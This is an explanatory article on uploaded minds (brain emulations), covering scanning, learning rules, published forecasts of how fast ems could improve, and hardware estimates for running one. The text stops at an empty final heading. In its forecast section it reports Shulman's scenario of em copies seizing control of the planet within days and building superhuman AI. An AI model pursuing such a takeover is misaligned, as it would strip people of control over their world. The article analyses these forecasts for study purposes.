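# How fast an uploaded mind could improve its own abilities, and why the estimates disagree

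## What is an uploaded mind, and what would count as improving it?

An uploaded mind, or em, is a computer emulation of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Making one would take whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has yet made an em. Because an em would be software, it could run faster than a brain, exist in many copies and undergo changes that no surgeon could make. Some writers expect the first ems to make themselves far more able within days or weeks, but others expect ems to stay near human level for a long time while only their speed and numbers grow. Part of the disagreement comes from what an em is and what people mean by improving it.

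*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation can match a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation must match them by reproducing the causes inside the system, down to a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or fail to find it. So an emulation should preserve whatever the original person could do, including skills that left no written record.

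### Scanning and update rules

Whole brain emulation has two parts, which require different kinds of knowledge. The first, scanning, means finding out which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. In the established method, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain and produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue to about twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes barely show. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, counts expansion microscopy among the advances that have made a mouse connectome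 look affordable.

The proteins may matter a good deal. A connectome gives the number of synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) between any two cells. But as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it does not give the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives or the electrical properties of the receiving cell. In an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a researcher who goes by the name davidad argues that thinking is too fast for chemicals to carry signals by diffusion any further than the tiny gap at a synapse. On this view, everything else that matters for thought must be electrical, and because voltages in tissue exist only across membranes, a scan can ignore most of what a cell contains. It would still have to record the densities of the membrane proteins that affect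 how a neuron responds, of which there are probably dozens of kinds. Davidad put the chance that these proteins will be a "blocker" at about 70%.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. Of these, 70.5% agreed that patterns of connection and synaptic strengths mainly maintain long-term memories, but the respondents reached no consensus on which physical features, or which scale of detail, are critical.

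Even a perfect scan records a brain at only one moment. To simulate that brain, programmers need equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs from one millisecond to the next. Neuroscientists have a range of these, from simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold to models that track individual types of ion channel. Programmers also need the update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to years. Learning and memory depend on these changes. Synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and over longer periods neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. The update rules are much harder to work out because the imaging methods that resolve single synapses across a whole brain destroy the tissue, so nobody can scan a brain, let its owner learn something, and scan it again to see what changed.

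### Copying a brain without understanding it

Uploading a mind does not require a theory of how people think, as the economist Robin Hanson argues in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Suppose researchers can divide the brain into small units, such as cells or synapses, each with a limited number of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. Suppose they also have a good enough model of how one such unit changes state when its neighbours act on it. They then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and simulate them all together. If each unit behaves roughly as it should, the whole will too, even if nobody knows what any large group of units does. Hanson compares this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, as long as they understand the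 language it is written in.

Hanson thinks a good enough model exists because ordinary physics and biochemistry are local and finite, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. The second reason is an empirical bet. Hanson expects that most models that fall just short, for instance by getting the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide.

If the argument holds, ems are easier to create than they look, but also harder to improve. A laboratory could have a working em of a gifted physicist and be able to change any synapse in it, yet have no idea which features of her brain make her gifted and know little more than before about which changes to make. How deep that ignorance would be is debatable. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that for the foreseeable future nobody will record the activity of most single neurons in a mammal's brain, so researchers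 will have to learn to infer what a neuron does from its shape and molecules, practising first on small animals. Researchers who succeed will know a great deal about neurons, but it is less clear that they will know much about reasoning, just as a complete account of transistors does not explain a chess program.

### Speed, number and quality

"Improvement" can mean a gain in speed, number or quality. A faster mind has the same thoughts sooner, so an uploaded programmer finishes work by Monday evening that used to take until Friday. A gain in number means more copies, so that one contract lawyer becomes a thousand, each with a different client. A gain in quality allows thoughts that the original mind could not have had, as when someone can now follow a proof that she could never follow before, however long she spent on it.

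Making an uploaded mind faster or running more copies of it takes hardware and someone willing to pay for it, but doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain works. So even writers who doubt that uploaded minds would become much cleverer tend to grant that they could become fast and numerous. Improving the quality of a mind's thinking does require that understanding, unless trial and error can substitute for it.

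Subjective time is time as the em experiences it, calendar time is time in the outside world, and the speed-up is the ratio of the first to the second. At a speed-up of 5, five subjective days pass in one calendar day, so a four-year degree takes 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 of a calendar year, or a little under ten months. Hanson imagined tiny robot-bodied ems running at about 260 times human speed. At that rate, the same degree would take less than six calendar days, and three calendar weeks would contain about fifteen subjective years. A forecast that an em will be far more accomplished within weeks may therefore assume only that it spends many subjective years on ordinary practice.

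Long study blurs the line between speed and quality. A person with an unaltered brain and three hundred years to read might arrive at ideas that nobody reaches in a normal lifetime. It seems best to count that as speed, since the original person could have done the same by living long enough. The gains may also stop eventually. Hanson allows that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, an uploaded mind might go mad or become less and less able to learn.

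### Why frozen synapses rule out study

All of this assumes that the em can learn. An emulation with frozen synapses has the fast equations but not the update rules, so its connections stay as they were when the brain was scanned. It could read a page, understand it and discuss it sensibly while the resulting neural activity lasted. Once that activity died away, the em would remember nothing of the page, however many times it had read it, because no synapse had changed.

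Running a frozen em faster would not help it improve, because its brain would be the same after a thousand subjective years of study as before. Copying it would not help either, because every copy would have the scanned person's skills and could never acquire others. Written notes could preserve some facts, but the em would have to keep rereading them, and practised skills are hard to write down. A frozen em might still be useful for short tasks, but it would struggle with any research project that depends on building up expertise.

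Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on learning, among other things, using a scale that runs from none, through changes that last seconds and then days, to learning over years. An em would need learning over years to educate itself. If its update rules were slightly wrong, the errors could build up with subjective time. An em running at five times normal speed would then show as much distortion after one calendar year as an em at normal speed would after five.

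### Where the research stands

As of December 2026, there is no human em and no complete mouse connectome. Working models exist for much smaller animals. Researchers have about ten complete connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and models that join a simulated nervous system to a simulated body reproduce basic behaviours. But even the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution.

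The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In September 2026 a project led by the Janelia Research Campus, with Google's help, published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest connectome so far by number of neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from an earlier fly connectome. They gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons set off the activity that goes with feeding.

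*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how Eon Systems linked Shiu's model to a simulated fly body that walks to food, stops to groom and eats. The brain model supplies only a few commands, such as turn, go forward and groom, through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to its body. Separate controllers, which earlier researchers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon Systems acknowledges that plasticity, learning, internal states such as hunger, and hormonal changes are largely missing, so the model is close to the frozen case, in an insect. In September, the male connectome set off a wave of online videos, including one of a virtual fly playing a video game. Mineault looked into the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The game-playing fly had overtrained on one music track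 and could not handle others.

Work on vertebrates is further behind. A fully proofread connectome of the larval zebrafish is in progress. Januszewski and Jain also describe a Columbia University-led study of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain. The study combined wiring with other data to produce what they call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain. Working out update rules requires this sort of research, though the study covers only one specialised region.

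The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The US programme BRAIN CONNECTS aims to map the wiring of the whole mouse brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Schons says the plan is to map about a thirtieth of the brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for the rest by 2033. That schedule looks fragile. Two Harvard-led teams that were to image ten cubic millimetres lost their federal funding, as reported in The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*.

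Large neuron counts can mislead. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The group had extrapolated the model's wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and the model had between a fifth and a tenth of the synapses it should have had. It also ran at 1/120 of real speed, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity.

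Estimates of when a human em might exist are rough. The most optimistic, prompted by davidad's plan, is uploads before 2040 "given unlimited funding". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "likely a few decades". Schons, who led the 2025 report, suggests that a first human brain emulation could come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. Schons calls this optimistic, with error bars of 20 to 50 years, and says it depends on success with a brain of under a million neurons. AI already traces many of the neurons and could speed up the modelling, but Schons doubts that it would shorten the whole schedule in proportion, because so much of the work is handling tissue. Participants in the davidad dialogue likewise place building instruments and running experiments among the steps hardest to automate.

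Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, without any one person's memories or personality, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains. An em of a particular person would therefore come later than Schons's date. A generic brain would have no physicist's or programmer's training to speed up or copy. Somebody would have to teach it, and it would need working update rules to learn.

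## How far apart are the estimates, and do they measure the same thing?

Since at least 1994, writers have been forecasting what would follow the first em. Their forecasts differ widely, partly because they were estimating different things. In one, a group of ems starts taking over the planet within days. In another, ems live through a thousand subjective years or more with minds much like ours.

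### Forecasts up to 2008

Hanson's 1994 essay predicts "a sharp transition" but gives no rates. A copied upload needs no childhood or schooling, so the upload population could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware and lenders would pay for it, and wages would fall. If scanning stayed expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might do almost all the work. Hanson assumed that people would still understand too little about the brain to alter it much, so the copies would have ordinary minds. The upload era would end once people could make larger changes, such as merging two copies or splitting off part of a mind, or once human-level AI became affordable.

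In March 1999 Billy Brown, writing on a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to exceed human limits, doubted that a lone upload could vastly improve its own brain. He thought many other uploads would exist by the time it finished its first crude modification. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Upgrading*, replied that the first upload would run at "days per second, or even years per second" before anyone had improved its brain. One day per second is a speed-up of 86,400 times, and one year per second is about 31 million times. Even at the lower speed, the first upload would have experienced some 1,650 years by the time a second one started a week later.

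Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, said he was not worried about uploads, although this sounds like a forecast of explosive self-improvement. He agreed with Brown that the brain would be extremely hard to understand, and he thought uploading would take such advanced technology that anyone who had it could more easily write a self-improving AI. So the two men broadly agreed about how hard it would be to raise an upload's ability, but disagreed about an upload's speed and about whether others would catch up in time to matter.

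The best-known exchange came in November 2008, in a series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts with their authors' comments on them. Hanson took ems as the test case and estimated that the first project to make a working em would probably be no more than about a year ahead of its rivals. The project would fairly easily cut the cost of running an em by several factors of ten, but further savings would quickly get harder to find. The economy would then settle into a new, faster rate of growth.

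Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, replied with a scenario in which a government scans loyal experts and copies them in huge numbers, with some copies running at a thousand or a million times human speed. After billions of person-years of work, the ems set up new infrastructure within days and extend their control to the rest of the planet. In a later comment, Shulman imagined an em that could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether Hanson really believed these copies could not build a superhuman AI within a calendar month. In that month they would do about 83 million person-years of work (a million copies, times a thousand, times a twelfth of a year).

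Shulman's estimate of days is for how long a project needs to turn its ems' work into power. His estimate of a month is for how long ems need to write a different kind of mind. Hanson had left such minds out of the discussion by assuming that no other machine intelligence existed. Neither estimate measures how long an em would take to make itself smarter.

James Miller, the other guest contributor, expected the first em to be much slower. He thought projects would race to build it as soon as hardware was barely good enough, so it might run on billions of dollars' worth of computers and still need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one, a speed-up of 0.1. Even the slower version of Yudkowsky's em would be nearly a million times as fast as Miller's.

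Yudkowsky commented in 2008 that ems by themselves would be "more of the same but faster". But he added that anyone who could make ems a thousand times cheaper to run without driving them insane would also know enough to upgrade them.

### Forecasts since 2008

Sandberg (2011), in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, loosely summarised two or three years of discussion at two research institutes. He wrote that making ems more intelligent looked like "a fairly slow development process" because the brain's architecture is messy and expensive to run, although people would no doubt eventually upgrade ems a long way. He therefore expected ems to bring a soft takeoff, meaning one gradual enough that no single agent comes to dominate. He noted a possible exception for huge numbers of copies of one person, which is close to Shulman's scenario. He didn't think anyone had a good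 theory for judging how likely the different speeds were.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the pace of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how strongly it resists improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, recalcitrance is hard to evaluate for whole brain emulation, but emulating an insect, which nobody has done yet, would make the path much clearer. Bostrom took seriously the possibility that machine intelligence in general could go from human level to far beyond it in days or hours, but that is not an estimate for emulations. He thought that crude, distorted emulations would probably come before faithful ones, and that the research would contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced either.

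*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives numbers for the 1994 scenario. The em economy might double every few weeks, and a typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed. But nobody would be able to usefully reorganise an em's mind "beyond a limited set of tweaks", by which Hanson means small changes that leave the brain's overall organisation unchanged.

Around the same time, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that uploads could set off an intelligence explosion without understanding their own brains, by repeatedly varying them and keeping the copies that did best. The contributor didn't estimate how long this would take. When the contributor raised the idea with Hanson, he reportedly could not rule out with much confidence that someone would make ems much cleverer this way, but he doubted that it would change em society dramatically.

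The range had not narrowed by 2026. Some opponents of emulation research, who fear that it will speed up AI, still assume that uploaded people would become very powerful by thinking fast and modifying how they think, but give no figure for the speed-up or the time involved. In the LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder works from today's chips and expects uploaded minds to run at roughly human speed, or about five times that at most. Each would use the computing power of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Djbinder also expects AI to reach human level before the first uploaded mind exists, and purpose-built AI systems to outperform uploaded minds at almost any mental work.

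The forecasts with calendar dates mostly concern when the first em will exist. Schons puts this in the late 2040s. Sandberg also built a Monte Carlo simulation of when whole brain emulation might emerge, which runs a simple model many times with randomly drawn assumptions about matters such as computing power. Neither forecast covers what happens afterwards, but the arrival date may affect how suddenly change follows. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a later transition would be more sudden because computers would have become cheaper in the meantime.

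### Four different quantities

The claims are about four different quantities. The first is one em's ability, meaning what a single mind can do, however long it takes. The second is the total research done by all ems, which depends on how many there are, how fast they run and for how long, so an estimate of speed-up gives one of these factors. The third is a project's lead over its nearest rival, and what it can do with that lead. The fourth is the time the economy takes to double.

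| What the claim measures | Who and when | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| One em's ability | Brown, quoted by Yudkowsky, 1999 | No vast improvements by a lone upload |
| | Sandberg, 2011 | Slow to raise; large gains in the long run |
| | Hanson, 2016 | A limited set of tweaks |
| | LessWrong case for evolutionary search, about 2016 | Superintelligence; no time given |
| | Opponents of emulation research, 2026 | Very powerful through speed and self-modification; no time given |
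| Total research by all ems | Yudkowsky, 1999 | First em at 86,400 times human speed or more |
| | Miller, 2008 | First em at a tenth of human speed |
| | Shulman, 2008 | Enough work in a month to build a superhuman AI |
| | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, 2026 | Ems at up to about 5 times human speed |
| One project's lead | Hanson, 2008 | Not much more than a year |
| | Shulman, 2008 | New infrastructure within days, then control of the planet |
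| Doubling time of the economy | Hanson, 1994 | Rapid growth in population and total wealth; no figure |
| | Hanson, 2016 | A few weeks |

An em takeoff is the calendar time ems take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. None of the claims about one em's ability gives a figure for this. The striking numbers in this debate are all for the other three quantities, which a writer can estimate by multiplying known things such as the number of copies and their clock speeds. Claims about ability use only words such as "slow" and "vast", and it would be a mistake to use Shulman's month or Hanson's few weeks as the missing figure.

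Some of the estimates disagree even when they measure the same thing. Hanson predicts limited tweaks, while the LessWrong contributor predicts an intelligence explosion. The estimates of total research also differ widely. Djbinder assumes 20,000 H100-equivalents per em, so the 100 million that might exist by the end of 2027 could run 5,000 ems if they all did nothing else. At five times human speed, those ems would do about 2,100 person-years of work in a month. Shulman's hypothetical workforce would do 40,000 times as much. Even his more modest starting point, many millions of copies at ordinary human speed, would do more than a hundred times as much as djbinder's ems. The comparison is a little unfair to Shulman, because real ems are probably decades away and would run on the hardware available then.

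### How a fast economy can have slow-changing minds

An economy can grow because it has more workers or because each worker produces more. Human economies can't add workers quickly, since a new one takes about twenty years to raise and train. In Hanson's em economy, factories can produce labour as fast as any other equipment.

Suppose an em economy starts with a million workers, and both the workers and the machines they use double every four weeks. After a year, or 13 doublings, there are about 8.2 billion workers, and total output has also grown by a factor of roughly 8,000. Output per em has not changed, and no em has become more intelligent. Conversely, an em in a laboratory could become far more able than any human while the economy outside kept growing by 3% a year.

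Hanson bases his figure of a few weeks on the time factories take today to make goods equal to their own mass, and on the pattern of past jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Neither depends on minds improving. He lists as a myth the idea that ems would make the economy grow much faster by thinking faster, and he expects innovation to matter less to ems than it does to us. The weak point of his estimate is manufacturing, because the economy could not double in weeks if new chip factories and power stations still took years to build. That delay would not affect whether somebody could make an em cleverer.

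Hanson expects most wages to go to ems copied from the thousand or so most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. If so, the average worker would be far more able than today's, without anyone editing a brain.

### What a year's lead is worth

A lead measured in months is hard to interpret without a growth rate. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, a firm that is one year behind its rival is about 3% smaller. If the rival's ems and machines doubled every four weeks throughout that year, the firm would be about 8,000 times smaller.

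Hanson does not expect a leading project to grow like that. He thinks it would spend its first months making ems cheaper, while information leaked out and rivals caught up. Shulman expects the leader to keep its method secret and put its own ems to work on better ems. He says organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, which would be long enough for his scenario. So both could expect a lead of less than a year and still disagree about whether the leader could take over.

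### When the clock starts, and whose clock it is

The forecasts also start at different moments. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast, Miller's and djbinder's start from the first working em. Shulman's starts when running an em engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a human one. Hanson's figure of a few weeks applies to an em economy that is already established.

These moments could be years apart. In djbinder's post, an hour of an em's work costs between 40 and 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. If that cost halved every two years, ems would become as cheap as the people they were copied from in roughly 11 to 15 years. If Hanson is right that the cost is easy to cut by several factors of ten at the start, the wait would be much shorter. Either way, a long and disappointing period after the first em would not be evidence against Shulman's forecast, because the period it covers would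 not yet have begun.

Subjective time also complicates the comparison. When Sandberg calls the upgrading of ems slow, he means slow as a society of ems would experience it. If they ran at a thousand times human speed, brain research that took them a century would be finished in 37 calendar days. The LessWrong contributor made a similar point about evolutionary search. Testing each altered copy might require giving it time to attempt difficult problems, so the search could take the ems a long time subjectively but still be quick in calendar time.

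Hanson extrapolates from earlier eras, admittedly roughly, that the age of em would last only a year or two of calendar time. By the same conversion, that is one or two thousand years for an em at the typical speed, several times longer than the few centuries after which he expects an em to become too inflexible to compete. If the era ended with substantially altered minds or human-level AI, as he suggested in 1994 that it might, a biological human would have waited a year or two for them.

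## How much faster and cheaper could an em run?

To run an em, a computer has to update its neurons and synapses, hold them all in memory, and carry signals between chips quickly enough. Published estimates of the arithmetic alone range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ operations per second, mostly because nobody knows how much of a brain cell's internal activity a program has to reproduce.

### Estimates of the arithmetic

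In their 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom gave separate estimates for simulating the brain at different levels of detail. The coarsest level they gave a figure for treats each population of neurons as a single unit. The next gives every neuron its own simple rule for firing. At the level they call electrophysiology, the program divides each neuron's branches into thousands of short compartments and tracks the voltage in each one. Finer levels add the cell's chemistry and, eventually, single molecules. Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap leaned towards fairly detailed electrophysiology.

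| Level of detail | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Year $1 million buys the arithmetic (fast trend / slow trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 / 2023 |
| Simple firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 / 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 / 2068 |
| Small molecules in the cell | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 / 2087 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 2048 / 2093 |
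| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 / 2201 |

The dates are based on the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper exponentially. On the fast trend, an em that needs ten times as much arithmetic would arrive only about four years later.

Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) estimate that the more realistic of their two human brain models would require 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology, mainly because their model has five compartments per neuron, compared with about ten thousand in the roadmap.

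Other estimates start from what the brain accomplishes. AI Impacts (2015) estimated how many connections signals cross in the brain each second. If brains need as much arithmetic per signal as computers do, this gives between 9 × 10¹⁵ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. One method takes the computation that artificial systems use to do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

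These lower figures are for matching the brain's performance at tasks. The builders of an em have less freedom because they are copying a particular person's brain. They can't leave out a mechanism just because another program does the same job without it.

### A 2026 estimate, step by step

Djbinder's 2026 estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents per em starts from the 2025 model, which has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The program updates each neuron and synapse 10,000 times per second of brain time. Updating a synapse takes about 8 operations, so each synapse needs 80,000 operations per second and all 170 trillion need 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The neurons need only 3 × 10¹⁷, about 2% of the total.

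An H100 gets most of its computing power from circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers, which suit AI models, but a simulation of the brain's sparse, irregular wiring can't use them. Without those circuits, one chip manages about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so an em at human speed would need about 209,000 chips. Fetching the data would take even more chips than the arithmetic. Each synapse takes up 16 bytes, and reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes per second. That would take 9 million H100s, or about 900,000 if the chips could mostly reuse data they had already fetched.

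Nearly all of this work is wasted. Neurons in the cortex send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, between one and five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9% of updates a synapse has nothing new to respond to. Between spikes, the state of a synapse fades along a known curve, so the program can ignore the synapse until the next spike and then calculate how far it has faded in a single step. That calculation takes about 100 operations. At one spike per second, it replaces 80,000 operations, an 800-fold reduction.

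The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because the neurons' voltages change constantly and the program still has to update them at every step. Total arithmetic falls from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, a factor of 44. Chips are also slow at reaching synapses scattered across their memory, and many spikes have to travel to other chips. Djbinder therefore allows for a saving of 10 to 50 times.

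Two more adjustments roughly cancel out. Including long-term learning, which the 2025 figure leaves out, doubles the work to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Storing numbers at half the precision doubles the speed of each chip, to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Reducing the work by a factor of about 22, in the middle of djbinder's range, leaves 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 10,000 chips. Djbinder gets about 5,000, apparently by counting the gain from half precision twice.

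The slip hardly affects the total, because memory now sets the number of chips. Skipping idle synapses saves no memory, since the program must keep the state of every synapse ready for the next spike. Learning doubles the storage for each synapse to 32 bytes, for a total of about 5 million gigabytes. Half precision reduces this to 3.5 million, so the em needs about 40,000 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each.

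Djbinder gets from 40,000 to the central figure of 20,000 by deleting weak synapses, and to 10,000 by deleting more. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. The em might later have strengthened some of those synapses by learning, so 40,000 looks like the safer figure for an em that must keep learning.

At $2 per chip per hour, an em would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap forecast that by 2019 a million dollars would buy enough memory for an electrophysiological model of a human brain. At djbinder's central price of $40,000 an hour, a million dollars would rent an em for 25 hours.

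Others agree that the main difficulty is no longer arithmetic. The announcement *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists memory capacity among the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains. In *How much compute is needed to run a human brain emulation*, Andregg (2023) divides the problem into memory, processors and the links between them, and considers the links a significant challenge. Andregg also thinks the task may be easier than people assume if simulating the brain's circuits is enough.

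### Why more chips may not buy more speed

Each step of the program covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so the computer has to finish a step within 100 microseconds to run at human speed, 20 microseconds to run at five times human speed, and 10 microseconds to run at ten times. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, that leaves about 9 microseconds for handling synapses and exchanging spikes. At ten times, updating the neurons alone takes longer than the 10 microseconds available.

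So djbinder's limit is about five times human speed, and even that may be optimistic. If an em needs 10,000 chips to do its arithmetic at human speed, 20,000 chips could run it only twice as fast.

Adding chips helps up to a point. Each chip then holds fewer neurons and finishes sooner, but the wait for messages doesn't get shorter. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If only a share *p* of a job can be divided among *n* processors, the job runs 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast as on one processor. With 99% of the work divisible and 1,000 processors, the speedup is 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91. With 2,000 processors it is about 95, and it can never exceed 100. Someone with 2,000 processors would therefore get more done by running two copies of the job at 91 times the original speed than one copy at 95.

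The same reasoning applies to an em. Suppose that at five times human speed, each step takes 20 microseconds, of which 11 are work that can be split among more chips and 9 are delay that extra chips don't shorten. With ten times as many chips, a step takes 1.1 + 9 = 10.1 microseconds, and the em runs at about ten times human speed. The owner pays ten times as much to double the em's speed, when the same 200,000 chips could run ten ems at the original speed. This slightly understates the benefit of adding chips, since some of the 9 microseconds is synapse work that they could share. If engineers cut the delay to 1 microsecond, the larger cluster could run the em at nearly 50 times human speed.

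Signals take several milliseconds to travel between distant brain regions, so the chips simulating those regions need not exchange spikes at every step. If they could exchange spikes only once per millisecond of brain time, they would have 10 microseconds for each exchange at 100 times human speed. A message takes about 1 microsecond to make a round trip across a present-day network, so the network would no longer be the tightest limit on speed.

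### The largest simulations so far

No simulation of a human-sized network has come close to human speed. The Fudan University model took 120 seconds to simulate one second of activity when its neurons fired 30 times a second. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier account of the same work, reports that the model took 65 seconds when they fired 7 times a second. All 14,012 chips had to wait for the slowest one.

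The Fudan model was also much less demanding than an em would be. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes time steps of one millisecond, ten times as long as djbinder assumes, and 224 terabytes of graphics memory, a sixteenth of what djbinder's em needs before any deletions. To run at five times human speed, a program would have to be more than 300 times as fast as Fudan's while taking ten times as many steps per simulated second, but an H100 is only about seven times as powerful as the chips Fudan used.

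Unlike the Fudan model, a newer simulation stores every synapse. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, each reduced to a square millimetre of surface. The model had 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, and on 32 chips it ran about 15 times slower than real time. Their new method cut the time needed to build the network from 686 seconds to 56, but hardly changed how fast the simulation ran. They identify sending spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for networks of simple neurons.

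Golosio and colleagues also ran a randomly wired network of 230 million neurons on 1,024 chips. They project that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex has. The group has not yet worked out how to grow and remove synapses across many chips during a run, so a model of that size could not yet learn in that way.

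Slow simulations don't prove that fast ones are impossible. According to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, researchers usually build the largest model their computer can hold and accept whatever speed they get. In 2007 a team that took more care over speed ran 8 million simple neurons only ten times slower than real time, partly by bundling all the spikes bound for the same machine into one message. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that even early ems would probably run close to human speed. Nothing since has ruled that out, but no human-scale simulation has come within a factor of 60 of human speed.

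### Hanson's thousandfold ems

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed over a very wide range, with typical ems running at about 1,000 times human speed. An em at that speed would cost 1,000 times as much per calendar hour as a human-speed em, but no more per subjective hour, so anyone who needed work done quickly would choose fast ems. The claim relies on the brain being highly parallel, so that an em's owner could double its speed by using twice as many processors, each simulating half as many neurons.

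On djbinder's hardware, an em's cost isn't proportional to its speed. An em at a tenth of human speed needs as much memory as one at five times human speed, so it uses as many chips and costs the same per calendar hour. Slow ems could take turns on the chips, but each swap would mean moving millions of gigabytes. At higher speeds, cost rises faster than speed because of the waiting.

Much of the disagreement is about which hardware to assume. Djbinder assumes H100s and the networks that join them in today's data centres. Hanson describes a mature em economy, perhaps a century away, whose factories build computers for ems above all else. At 1,000 times human speed, a step of 0.1 milliseconds has to finish in 0.1 microseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so this is physically possible if the machine is compact. But an H100 takes longer than that just to fetch a number from its main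 memory. An em at that speed would need each synapse's data stored right beside the circuits that use it.

Neuromorphic chips, whose layout imitates networks of neurons, are built in roughly this way. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that imitate neurons and run about 1,000 times faster than biological ones, though one chip has only 512 of these circuits. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 machine with 1,152 digital chips, holds 1.15 billion simple neurons, which Intel says can run 20 times faster than a human brain. A human brain has over a thousand times as many synapses as Hala Point can hold. These machines show that Hanson's speeds are possible for small networks of simple neurons. They don't yet show that a whole brain could run that fast, or that the price would be proportional to the speed.

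Specialised hardware has a drawback for early ems. The more of the neuron model a designer builds into the circuits, the harder the model is to correct later, so it makes sense to wait until the equations are settled. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that cheap special-purpose hardware might bring an improvement of several factors of ten, and gave the consumer graphics chip as their example. Djbinder's estimate assumes the successors of those chips, so it already includes some of that gain.

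### Can engineers cut corners without understanding the brain?

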